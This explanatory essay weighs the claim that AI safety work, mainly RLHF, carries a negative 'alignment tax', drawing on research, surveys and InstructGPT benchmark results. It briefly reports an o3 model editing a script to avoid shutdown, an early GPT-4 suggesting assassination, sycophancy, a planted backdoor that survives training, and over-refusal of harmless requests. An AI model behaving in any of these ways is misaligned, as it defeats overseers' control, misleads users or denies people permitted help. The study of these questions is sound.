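# Does AI safety work pay for itself? The claim of a negative alignment tax

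## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An alignment tax is the extra money, developer time and computation needed to make an AI system safe rather than leave it unsafe, plus any performance lost. This is the definition used on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the vocabulary took shape. An aligned system here is one that reliably does what its developers and users want and does not help anyone do serious harm. The size of the tax matters because AI companies compete. If the safe version of a product costs more or does less, companies have a reason to sell the unsafe one.

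Some researchers now argue that the tax is negative. In the strongest version of their argument, safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers, to make models less toxic and less dangerous. The technique also made the models much more useful. Every leading developer then adopted it, including some with little interest in safety, because a company without it could not keep up. They conclude that whatever safety RLHF brought carried no net tax, and that if more techniques like it exist, companies will adopt them out of self-interest.

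A negative alignment tax, which some researchers call an alignment bonus, is the case in which the aligned system is worth more than the alternative after subtracting all costs. This is a demanding condition, because safety training may raise a model's test scores and still cost its developer more in wages, computing and delay than the higher scores will ever bring in.

### How developers train a language model

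In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict each next fragment from the ones before it. The result is called a raw model or base model. It has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. If given a question, it may continue with more questions, because a page that contains one question often contains others. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) that such models are hard to manage "because they aren't trying to help you".

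RLHF starts from the raw model and has three steps. First, the developer collects demonstrations, which are good answers that people write to sample prompts, and trains the model to imitate them. The model then answers questions instead of continuing their text, though not consistently.

The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual set-up, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person would prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made.

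The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its state after training on the demonstrations. Without the penalty, the language model tends to learn to produce odd text that scores highly but that no person would like.

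RLHF teaches a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Raters can reward following instructions, declining dangerous requests, or both. A developer who rewards only instruction-following gets a helpful-only model, which does not refuse harmful requests. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer tester, found a "purely helpful" early version of GPT-4 "totally amoral", according to *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay from Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. At one point the model suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress.

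An aligned model can be compared with at least two systems, the raw model and the helpful-only model. The one a researcher picks is the baseline, and whether the tax is positive or negative can depend on that choice. An aligned model that easily beats the raw model may still be less useful to many customers than a helpful-only one.

### From a tax to a bonus

According to Wiktionary, the phrase "alignment tax" goes back to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. Yudkowsky had framed the idea in terms of time in his 2017 page "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which is on the reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry.

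*Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of Christiano's talk, focuses on what he calls intent alignment, or whether a system is trying to do what people want, rather than whether it is competent at doing it. The tax is the gap between an AI "robustly trying to do what I want" and the most capable AI one could have by giving that up. Christiano describes two ways of dealing with it. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or finding ways to align existing kinds. Neither Christiano nor LessWrong describes a negative tax. LessWrong's scale runs from No Tax, where aligning a system loses nothing, to Max Tax, where it loses everything and alignment is in practice impossible.

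Experiments soon suggested that the tax might even be negative. Wiktionary quotes a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who reported that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes", and a 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers said they wanted to avoid a tax because it would push people toward unaligned models. By the end of 2022, Leike had written that alignment training sometimes raised scores on standard tests, which he called a negative performance tax. Elicit's essay uses the term "alignment windfalls" for investments that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to improve its bottom line within the next 3 to 12 months. The essay describes RLHF as one that "easily pays for itself".

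The fullest statement of the claim is *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published in September 2024 by AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment research group. AE Studio argues that commercial pressure to make AI more capable is so strong that safety techniques that work against it will lose, while techniques that add capability will spread by themselves. If the safety is part of what makes a system capable, companies cannot easily drop the safety and keep the capability. AE Studio's main example is RLHF, and it notes that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than the raw model it was built from. It also cites process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, and more speculative work on "prosocial" designs, in which a system would weigh other agents' interests as part of its own goals.

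AE Studio hedged this claim more than later summaries tend to. Its post calls the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and grants that RLHF probably won't keep working as models grow more powerful. The post also allows that trade-offs can remain under a negative tax. The trade-off between performance and safety can be drawn as a curve. A new technique can shift the whole curve outward, so that a developer gets more of both than before, but the curve still slopes, and further gains in safety may reduce performance. A technique can therefore have a negative tax as a whole even if its last and strictest part has a positive one.

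Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, narrowed the claim further in the discussion that followed. He wrote that some techniques can serve either safety or capability, depending on how a developer applies them, and that these have no negative tax in themselves. Others inherently improve both, because the capability gain is part of how the technique works. He gave RLHF as the best example of the second kind, but it is hard to put in that group because the same procedure can produce a helpful-only model.

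The post opens with a survey that *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) had described in May. About 125 alignment researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. About 70% disagreed somewhat or strongly with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed with "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals". Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and expected far more hostility to capabilities work than there was.

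These answers only weakly support a negative tax. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone by posting a form on LessWrong, and they call the project exploratory, but the larger problem is that neither statement mentions whether safety work makes a model perform better or worse. Somebody who believes that safety always reduces a model's performance by a third can consistently reject both, because two goals may compete for the same money without excluding each other, and "some probability" of advancing capabilities may be a risk worth taking. The explanation Berg and colleagues offered in May is even evidence against a negative tax. They suggested that respondents saw capabilities research moving so fast that alignment work was unlikely to add much to it. If alignment work adds little to capability, it doesn't produce a negative tax that way. The survey does show that many people in the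 field were open to work that advances both, and did not know how many of their colleagues were too.

In February 2025 AE Studio took the argument to policymakers with *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025). The essay compares alignment to solar power, which people bought because it was cheap once its price had fallen from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. The argument is less hedged than it was the year before. The essay concedes that nobody expects every technique to have a negative tax, but it tells policymakers that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". A second version, Rosenblatt's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025), keeps most of the text but replaces the solar comparison with one to the F-16, a light fighter aircraft whose design military leaders at first dismissed as naive.

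Both versions rest on the same list of ten research papers. Most of the techniques in them train or prompt a model to criticize, check or revise answers, or steer it more precisely toward what the user asked for. Two improve harmlessness along with other qualities. One averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. It is on the list because the model loses little of its earlier knowledge, which is evidence of a small tax rather than a negative one. None of the ten removes dangerous knowledge from a model. The list may well show that better-controlled models are better products, but it is no evidence that the same is true of models that can do less.

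Rosenblatt reached a wider audience in June 2025 with *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, published in the Wall Street Journal. The article opened with a test by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model, in 79 of 100 trials, edited a script that would have shut it down. He argued from this result that alignment was urgent. By 2026 a version of the economic argument had supporters elsewhere. Will Rinehart made one in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Contrary to a familiar worry, he argued, the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

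AE Studio's own position has changed since the 2024 case, which relied chiefly on the example of RLHF. AE Studio now lists RLHF with refusal training and output filters as methods that shape a model's behavior and "don't align the model underneath". Its remaining claim is a prediction that as systems keep learning after release, only alignment that also makes them more capable will last, because further improvement would strip out any other kind. The claim has also become broader. AE Studio's *Media & writing* page summarizes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article with the claim that alignment "improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge". Cordoning off knowledge is different from making a model follow instructions, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

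### Three taxes and an exchange rate

"Alignment tax" is a widely used term, but it long had no precise meaning. In February 2026, Young observed in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that nobody had formally characterized it, and proposed a geometric definition based on how a model represents concepts internally. Leike's earlier scheme, which is less exact but easier to apply to a business, separates three kinds of alignment tax.

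A performance tax is a drop in some capability, from level Z in the unaligned model to level Z′ in the aligned model. The tax can differ from one capability to the next, so alignment may make a model worse at translation but better at following instructions.

A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work: researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who write demonstrations and compare answers. For InstructGPT, the RLHF-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3, Leike put this at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost, and called the figure a rough guess. Most of the expense does not grow with model size, so the same work is a smaller share of the development cost of a more expensive model.

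A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. For GPT-3, OpenAI took about nine months to collect prompts, demonstrations and comparisons, train on them and test the result. By the time Leike wrote, a comparable effort took about three months because OpenAI could use existing data and code. He warned against extrapolating this trend, because the same techniques will stop working once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and developers will have to build others.

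Months, dollars and test scores can't be added together without a common unit. Leike proposed converting performance losses into the extra computation the aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the unaligned one. A simple way to use extra computation is to sample several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match one from the unaligned model, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%.

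In Leike's other example, the aligned model needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest. He multiplied 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but the unaligned model also produces one answer on those tasks, so only three of the four are extra. Average computation per task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the unaligned model's, so the tax is 30%, as a reader of the post pointed out. In general, if the aligned model samples n answers on a fraction f of tasks, the tax is f × (n − 1). This formula leaves out the work of picking the best answer, which is small if a reward model does it and large if a person does.

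An alignment tax measured in computation can also be negative. If the raw model would need four answers to match one from the aligned model, the aligned model gets the same result with a quarter of the computation, a tax of −75%. Leike thought the true figure for everyday use might be even lower. Most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to a raw model of similar size, and he expected them to keep preferring it even if OpenAI used much more computation on the raw model's answers.

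How large a tax a developer can bear depends on how much competition it faces. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. Without competition, a developer can tolerate a much larger tax. Leike imagined using AI to do the alignment research for each new model, at 1% of that model's development cost. A 1,000% tax on the research would add ten times its original cost, bringing the total to 11% of the development cost, which a developer could accept.

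### Controlling a model and limiting it

Leike cautioned that the figures showing his customers preferred InstructGPT did not account for content restrictions, which might carry their own performance tax. His caveat separates two kinds of safety measure, alignment training like InstructGPT's and content restrictions.

A controllability measure makes a model do what its developer or user intends, or makes its work easier to check. One example is training a model on comparisons in which people favor the answer that best follows the instruction. There is an obvious reason to expect such a measure to pay for itself: a customer who wants a contract summarized and a safety researcher who worries about models ignoring instructions both want the model to follow instructions better.

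A capability-limiting measure makes some of a model's abilities unavailable, either by withholding them or by removing them. Withholding leaves the ability in the model and blocks its use. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse questions about making nerve agents, or put a filter between the model and the user. The knowledge is still in the model, so people can reach it if they find a way around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. Removal keeps the ability out of the model or deletes it. A developer may strip papers on dangerous pathogens from the pretraining text, or train the finished model further to make it lose what it learned from such papers, which researchers call unlearning. Some designs fall in between. AE Studio has worked with Anthropic on training that confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off. Switching a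 module off withholds the knowledge, while shipping a copy of the model without the module comes closer to removal.

Chemical engineers have long made a similar distinction between inherent safety and add-on safeguards. Inherent safety means designing a hazard out of a plant, for instance by using a less toxic solvent, while an add-on safeguard, such as a relief valve or an alarm, contains a hazard that remains. Engineers compare the two by life-cycle cost, which covers everything from design to closure, including safeguard maintenance and expected accidents. If they compared costs over a shorter period, the add-on could look cheaper than it is.

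It is harder to see how capability-limiting measures would produce a bonus, since a customer whose request is refused gets nothing for the money. These measures can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which turns away people they were never meant to stop. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Leike noted that two less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted, though he added that the products also differed in other ways. Any return would have to come from avoiding harm. Elicit's essay makes that argument about the early GPT-4 that recommended assassination, which it describes as a liability OpenAI could not have wanted on the market.

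Leike's exchange rate, the extra computation needed to restore a lost ability, also stops working here. If sampling a hundred answers recovered a recipe for a nerve agent, the block would have failed. If the block works, no amount of computation is enough, and the tax on that one ability is infinite by design. Researchers can still measure the damage to neighboring abilities, such as answering a medical student's questions about toxins, and the expense of building and maintaining the block.

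## Arguments about which costs to count

### The choice of baseline

AE Studio's main evidence for a negative tax is that GPT-4 is far more useful than the raw model behind it. In a reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a reader objected that the training between the two has separate effects. It teaches the model to answer questions, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. The training as a whole can therefore make the model much more useful even if teaching it to refuse makes it less so.

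An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose a model is worth what customers would pay for its work, ignoring accidents, reputation and the cost of training. The raw model is worth 100, a helpful-only model 180, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless 172. The helpful and harmless model is worth 72 more than the raw model, but harmlessness training has made it worth 8 less than the helpful-only model. Both figures are correct, but only the loss of 8 is relevant to whether training a model to refuse pays for itself.

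Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the raw model's score on general tests minus its score after safety training, which may have several stages. The invented model has a tax of −72 by that formula. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts from a finished reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers, and counts only the reasoning ability lost in later safety training. The invented model's tax is 8 by this measure.

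Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, isolated the cost of safety by comparing four open models that refuse harmful requests with copies altered to remove the internal direction responsible for refusals. GPT-5-mini judged each pair's answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the cost of safety was the share of comparisons that the altered copy won. Ordinary test questions would have missed much of this cost, because they rarely set off a model's safety training. Counting refusals would also have missed some of it. On two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained little of the cost, because the safety-trained models did answer, but often with less usable detail.

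A small loss of usefulness can also be misleading. One of the models, Qwen3, lost little usefulness in some languages because its safety training had little effect there, which left those users exposed to more harmful answers. A comparison of usefulness therefore needs to measure safety too. The altered copy also only approximates a helpful-only model, and Yoon and colleagues chose questions likely to trigger the safety training. An average customer asks few such questions, so the figures describe the loss of usefulness where it is probably largest.

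The raw model still has some merit as a baseline. Raters given no particular instructions will probably reward answers for being decent as well as useful, so a helpful-only model may take slightly more work to create. The first reader to answer AE Studio made this point, but added that the finished model still has an alignment tax in use, since people often complain about its refusals. The extra work is probably small, because a developer who wants raters to ignore harm only has to give them different instructions.

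### Whether a tax can be negative at all

LessWrong's scale for the alignment tax stops at zero, and the same reader thought it should, for a simple mathematical reason. Let V be the value of the best system a developer could build, and V′ the value of the best safe system. Every safe system is also a system the developer could build, so V′ cannot exceed V, and the tax, V − V′, cannot be negative. If safety research turns up something useful, a developer can use that part and leave the rest. In the invented example, it can sell the model worth 180.

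The reader gave an example from their own research, in which an AI agent can pause before it acts and predict what the action will lead to. Checking whether the action will work and how much it will cost makes the agent more capable, but also checking whether the action is ethical takes slightly longer. Safety researchers may have invented the pause, but a developer interested only in performance can keep it and drop the ethical check.

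Another reader would apply the floor of zero to the field as a whole. If 90% of alignment methods increased capability cost-effectively, developers would adopt those anyway, and the other 10% would still be a tax. *SAVeR²* defines the tax as zero whenever reasoning improves or stays level after safety training, however large the improvement. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a plain subtraction, so an improvement would count as a negative tax.

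AE Studio answered by pointing to Rosenblatt's class of techniques that inherently improve both safety and capabilities. It expects safety researchers to find more of these techniques, so useful that even "greedy capitalists" will have to adopt them. This is a good answer to part of the objection, because the mathematics assumes that a developer already knows every system it could build. In practice, developers search a small part of what is possible, and safety researchers may search where nobody else would. If they find something valuable, V rises.

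But that is a return on the research, and it doesn't show that the safe version is worth more once everyone knows the technique. After that, its value depends on whether a competitor can separate the useful part from the safe part. A competitor can easily leave out refusals, as the helpful-only version of GPT-4 showed, but it is much harder to leave out instruction-following, because most customers have little use for a model that ignores instructions. The zero-floor objection is therefore strong against the claim that harmlessness pays for itself, but much weaker against the same claim about controllability.

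A more abstract version of the dispute concerns future AI with settled goals of its own. A reader argued that an agent pursuing goal A must do worse at A if it also has to serve goal B. AE Studio proposed building other agents' interests into A from the start, which would remove the conflict for the agent. It suspects that many social abilities depend on such a design. A customer who cares only about the original A might still prefer an agent without the addition, so AE Studio's answer holds only if the social abilities make up for any loss in performance on the original A.

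### Three quantities with one name

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. A further reply to AE Studio separated three quantities that people might mean by "alignment tax":

- the difference in difficulty between building the safe transformative AI closest to present technology and building the dangerous one closest to it (transformative AI is AI powerful enough to remake society);
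- the expected extra difficulty of building transformative AI, over all the ways it is likely to come about, if it has to be safe;
- the average amount that work on alignment takes away from the usefulness of AI in general.

AE Studio's evidence is about usefulness, and alignment work can make AI more useful even while safe transformative AI remains harder to build than the dangerous kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous system is ten years of research away and a safe one is fifteen. A technique that makes all models easier to direct might save two years on each. AI would then be more useful, but the safe system would still arrive five years after the dangerous one. If the technique instead saved three years on the dangerous system and two on the safe one, the gap would grow to six years.

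AE Studio accepted the distinction. It answered that it was celebrating only the alignment techniques that would lead the builders of the most capable AI to choose a safe method over an unsafe one with similar capability gains. In the example, such a technique would have to save more years on the safe system than on the dangerous one. GPT-4's advantage over its raw model is not evidence for or against that.

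### Whether RLHF counts as safety work

The argument so far assumes that RLHF makes models safer. If it doesn't, then RLHF, the best-known example of a negative tax, only makes a better product.

One common definition of alignment is doing what the programmer or user intends. The opening post of *Alignment and capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that by this definition a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and better aligned. A reply uses an older, stricter definition, which covers only methods that keep working after AI has become much more capable than people and their institutions. AE Studio itself doubts that RLHF would meet that definition.

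In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) argues that nobody can reliably sort research by its effects. RLHF, for example, makes models both more obedient and more capable. He proposes sorting research by its aims instead. Most machine learning research tries to improve average performance, while he argues that alignment research should focus on the worst things a model might do, which may be very rare, and try to understand how a model thinks as well as how it behaves. He places RLHF halfway between average-case and worst-case work, and on the side of engineering rather than understanding.

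*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored a few dozen chat models on general capability, using 12 standard tests, and checked how closely various safety tests tracked that score. The safety tests included two popular measures of how well people like a model's answers, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena had 62.1%. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the preference measures behave much like capability tests. A higher preference score is therefore poor evidence that a model has become safer. Neither measure was built to detect harm, so the finding does not show whether RLHF also reduces it.

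A harsher charge is that RLHF makes matters worse. It teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, and one reader argued to AE Studio that this covers up failures and makes researchers think they are making progress. The reader also noted that RLHF can train an AI to remove spam or to write it, and thought writing it was the easier task. AE Studio answered that RLHF clearly makes today's models safer, since by default they do not tell people who ask how to make anthrax. That is a fair defense against misuse, but it does not address failures that people cannot see.

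Critics also say that RLHF hastened dangerous AI by making language models profitable. Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, replied to both charges in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). On hidden failures, he pointed out that researchers can still study them by training models without RLHF, or with weak raters whose judgments stronger raters then check. He argued that without RLHF, companies would patch the visible problems in cruder ways. He also thought that researchers could make little progress on harder problems until they had built basic solutions. More ambitious plans, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, use much of the same machinery. He did not claim that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

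On speed, Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF before long and that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano credited the chat interface and easy access instead. After the commenter explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of perhaps $200–500 billion, Christiano could accept an increase of 2–5%, and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter still thought the money unusually harmful, because more of it would go directly into building such AI.

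These two defenses of RLHF are in tension. Christiano's reply on speed works best if RLHF added little commercial value beyond what imitation training would have given, but AE Studio's economic argument is stronger the more value RLHF added. Both can be partly right, because imitation training is also a way to make a model do what people ask, and RLHF may have become more valuable over time, as Christiano expected. But the more commercial value RLHF added over imitation, the more it would have sped up AI development. Anyone who considers that speedup dangerous should count it against RLHF, although the developer who profits from it will not.

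### Taxes that change with strictness and capability

A safety technique may benefit a developer at first but stop doing so as the developer applies more of it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI* (2021) that any powerful AI will have settings that trade capability for safety. One of his examples is testing before release. Some testing helps developers understand and improve their system, but past a certain point, more testing improves only safety and takes staff, money and computing away from the next model. Requiring human approval of an AI's plans and limiting its access to money and the internet work similarly.

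AE Studio acknowledges that such trade-offs can remain even when the alignment tax is negative. A developer guided by profit would stop testing when another week of it costs more than it returns, which may be well before the system is safe enough for everybody else. Byrnes expected some people to choose the less safe setting because they are ambitious, optimistic, or desperate to solve an urgent problem.

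Byrnes did not think this ruled out every method with such a setting. He considered a method hopeless only if no amount of time or money would let the safe AI match what an unsafe one can do, and the safe AI was also too limited to help with safety research. Otherwise, he thought the aim should be to make the tax as low as possible. In the comments, Koen Holtman objected that the lowest tax is not always best for society, because a law needs settings that outsiders can check. Byrnes agreed that such checks would help, but maintained that people are more likely to evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax, however good the enforcement.

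The tax can also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares two kinds of technical problem. Some have a solution that engineers can keep applying with little effort. For example, error-correcting codes deal with noisy signals, and fire-resistant materials protect buildings much larger than the ones they were developed for. Others need continuing effort, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Most real problems are a mixture, with a large part that can be solved once and a smaller part that needs continuing effort.

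Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by the total investment in each, in dollars or researcher-months, so that both fit on one graph. The safety tax at a given level of capability is the safety investment needed to avert the danger, divided by the investment in capability. He expects this ratio to be low while a technology is weak, to peak while researchers are still working out how to make it safe, and then to settle at a long-run level. For AI, he thinks the peak probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A safety tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy for companies and governments to meet, while a peak of 1,000 times the capability investment would take very serious coordination. A peak is also harder to meet if it comes suddenly or lasts a long time.

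The graph also allows for uncertainty. Each level of acceptable risk has its own curve, and a society that wants less risk has to invest more. The curves lie close together for a problem that engineers understand well, where extra safety mostly means adding redundancy. They may lie far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe.

Cotton-Barratt defines the tax as the investment safety requires, without subtracting any benefits, so it can't be negative. His argument is still a reason not to extrapolate from a bonus on today's models, because a bonus at one level of capability is little evidence of how much investment safety will require at the next.

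Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, has begun to measure how the requirement grows. For one risk at a time, he asks how much effort a given method needs to hold that risk at a fixed level in a model of size N. He assumes that the effort follows a power law, B = aN^α. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, holding the risk at that level takes a shrinking share of the budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when it is above 1.

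The early results differ by risk. For small text classifiers, the computation needed to keep attacks from succeeding more than 10% of the time grew with model size N as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent for correcting false answers was −0.05, so the effort hardly changed with size. The exponent for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether it was above or below 1. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. Safety training that did not target the trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of five model sizes.

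Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. He proves that when several risks grow at different rates, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the total grows on large ones, which explains some of his caution. Suppose that in a small model a slow-growing risk (α = 0.5) takes 99 units of effort and a fast-growing one (α = 1.5) takes 1. In a model 100 times larger, they take 990 and 1,000. In a model 10,000 times larger, they take 9,900 and 1,000,000, so the fast-growing risk has gone from 1% of the effort to 99%.

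### When a measure pays its developer

These arguments can be turned into a test for a single measure, provided that the baseline is the best product the developer could sell without it. The measure pays if

L + R + S > U + C.

- L is the losses it prevents that the developer would otherwise bear, such as lawsuits, fines and withdrawn products.
- R is the extra revenue from customers who value reliability or trust the product more.
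- S is the saving on other safeguards that the measure makes unnecessary.
- U is the value of the uses that customers lose.
- C is the cost of building and running the measure.

The harmlessness training in the invented example has a U of 8. Suppose it also costs 1 to build and run, prevents losses of 5, brings in 3 from customers who trust the model more, and saves 2 on other safeguards. The developer gains 10 and gives up 9, so the training pays even though it makes the model less useful. If the developer would bear only half of those losses, because the other half falls on people who cannot sue, L drops to 2.5 and the total gain to 7.5. The training then no longer pays, although it prevents just as much harm.

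A controllability measure can pay for itself through R alone. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), a post on AI researcher Beren's blog, argues that constraints often give a language model its economic value. A raw model can produce an enormous range of text. RLHF greatly narrows that range, but a much larger share of what remains is useful, and customers will often give up some capability for reliability. Some uses may be lost here too, for instance among writers who liked the raw model's variety, but these losses are unlikely to outweigh the gain from a model that follows instructions.

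For a capability-limiting measure, R has to come from customers other than those whose requests it blocks. A school or hospital, for example, might choose the model because nobody can use it for certain purposes. These customers will contribute to R only if they can tell that the limit works. Without them, any return has to come from prevented losses and savings on other safeguards.

How much a developer saves by limiting a model depends on the kind of limit. Keeping knowledge of dangerous pathogens out of the model altogether might reduce the need for filters and monitoring, but if the model has the knowledge and only withholds it, the developer still has to guard against jailbreaks. Safety work can also save a company money by preventing accidents, but a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage bears at most a tenth of it, so a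 company that considers only its own losses counts the smallest share of the damage from the worst accidents.

Some limits cost the developer almost nothing. Beren's example is a limit on planning billions of years ahead, an ability that features in some scenarios of AI catastrophe but that no customer today would pay for, so U is close to zero. Limiting knowledge of viruses is different, because vaccine researchers want much of the same knowledge as weapon-makers, and a limit that affects both will lose the developer some legitimate business.

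C includes the difficulty of implementing a technique, as well as wages and computing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to implement, and says that its own method, which adds synthetic text to the existing training data, needs no new algorithms. C should also include what the money could have earned elsewhere. A reader objected to AE Studio that if a company knows a cheaper way to increase capability, spending the money on alignment is a positive tax, even when alignment also increases capability. AE Studio replied that an alignment technique may sometimes be the cheapest way to get a particular capability, in which case the objection fails.

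Developers do not always decide by a calculation like this, so a company's use of a measure is weak evidence that the measure pays for itself. Beren expected a few large, cautious companies to dominate the market, with enough slack to afford small alignment taxes. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes developers that share safety researchers' concerns but are short of time from developers under pressure from regulators, the public or their own staff. The first group will choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, while the second will choose whatever relieves the pressure at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety. Such pressure can also change whether a measure pays for itself, because a fine for leaving it out counts among the losses it prevents. The same filter may therefore be a net cost to a company in one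 country and pay for itself in another.

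## Before-and-after tests of alignment training

Most of the evidence for a negative tax comes from experiments in which a developer trains a raw model to be more aligned, then compares the original and trained versions on the same tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments in 2021 and 2022, on models much weaker than today's.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and rank answers to about 33,000. The prompts were mostly ones that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page. OpenAI trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that are usually counted to measure its size.

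In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose requests were not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of instructions and good answers, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

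Ouyang and colleagues ran several checks on this result. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences, and so did contractors who judged answers to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, to see whether any extra training would produce the same gain. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, so most of the gain probably came from training on the kind of work customers wanted. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

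The training also lowered the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text; and on translation from French to English. To limit these losses, Ouyang and colleagues combined the reinforcement learning updates, which pushed the model toward answers that the reward model scored highly, with pretraining updates, which trained it to predict ordinary text. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

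| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

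The pretraining updates more than reversed the decline on HellaSwag, and they reversed the decline on SQuAD when the prompt contained examples. Translation stayed 3 to 5 points below GPT-3. The worst result was on DROP without examples, where the score fell by more than half and barely recovered. A model trained only on the demonstrations had already fallen to 15.8, so most of that decline came before reinforcement learning began. That may be why pretraining updates during reinforcement learning helped so little.

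The repair doubled the time the reinforcement learning took, because it added pretraining updates. OpenAI in effect accepted a higher development tax in return for a lower performance tax. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a fix that would have added less training time, a heavier penalty on drifting from the model's earlier state. In the smallest model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the scores, and the reward model rated the answers lower.

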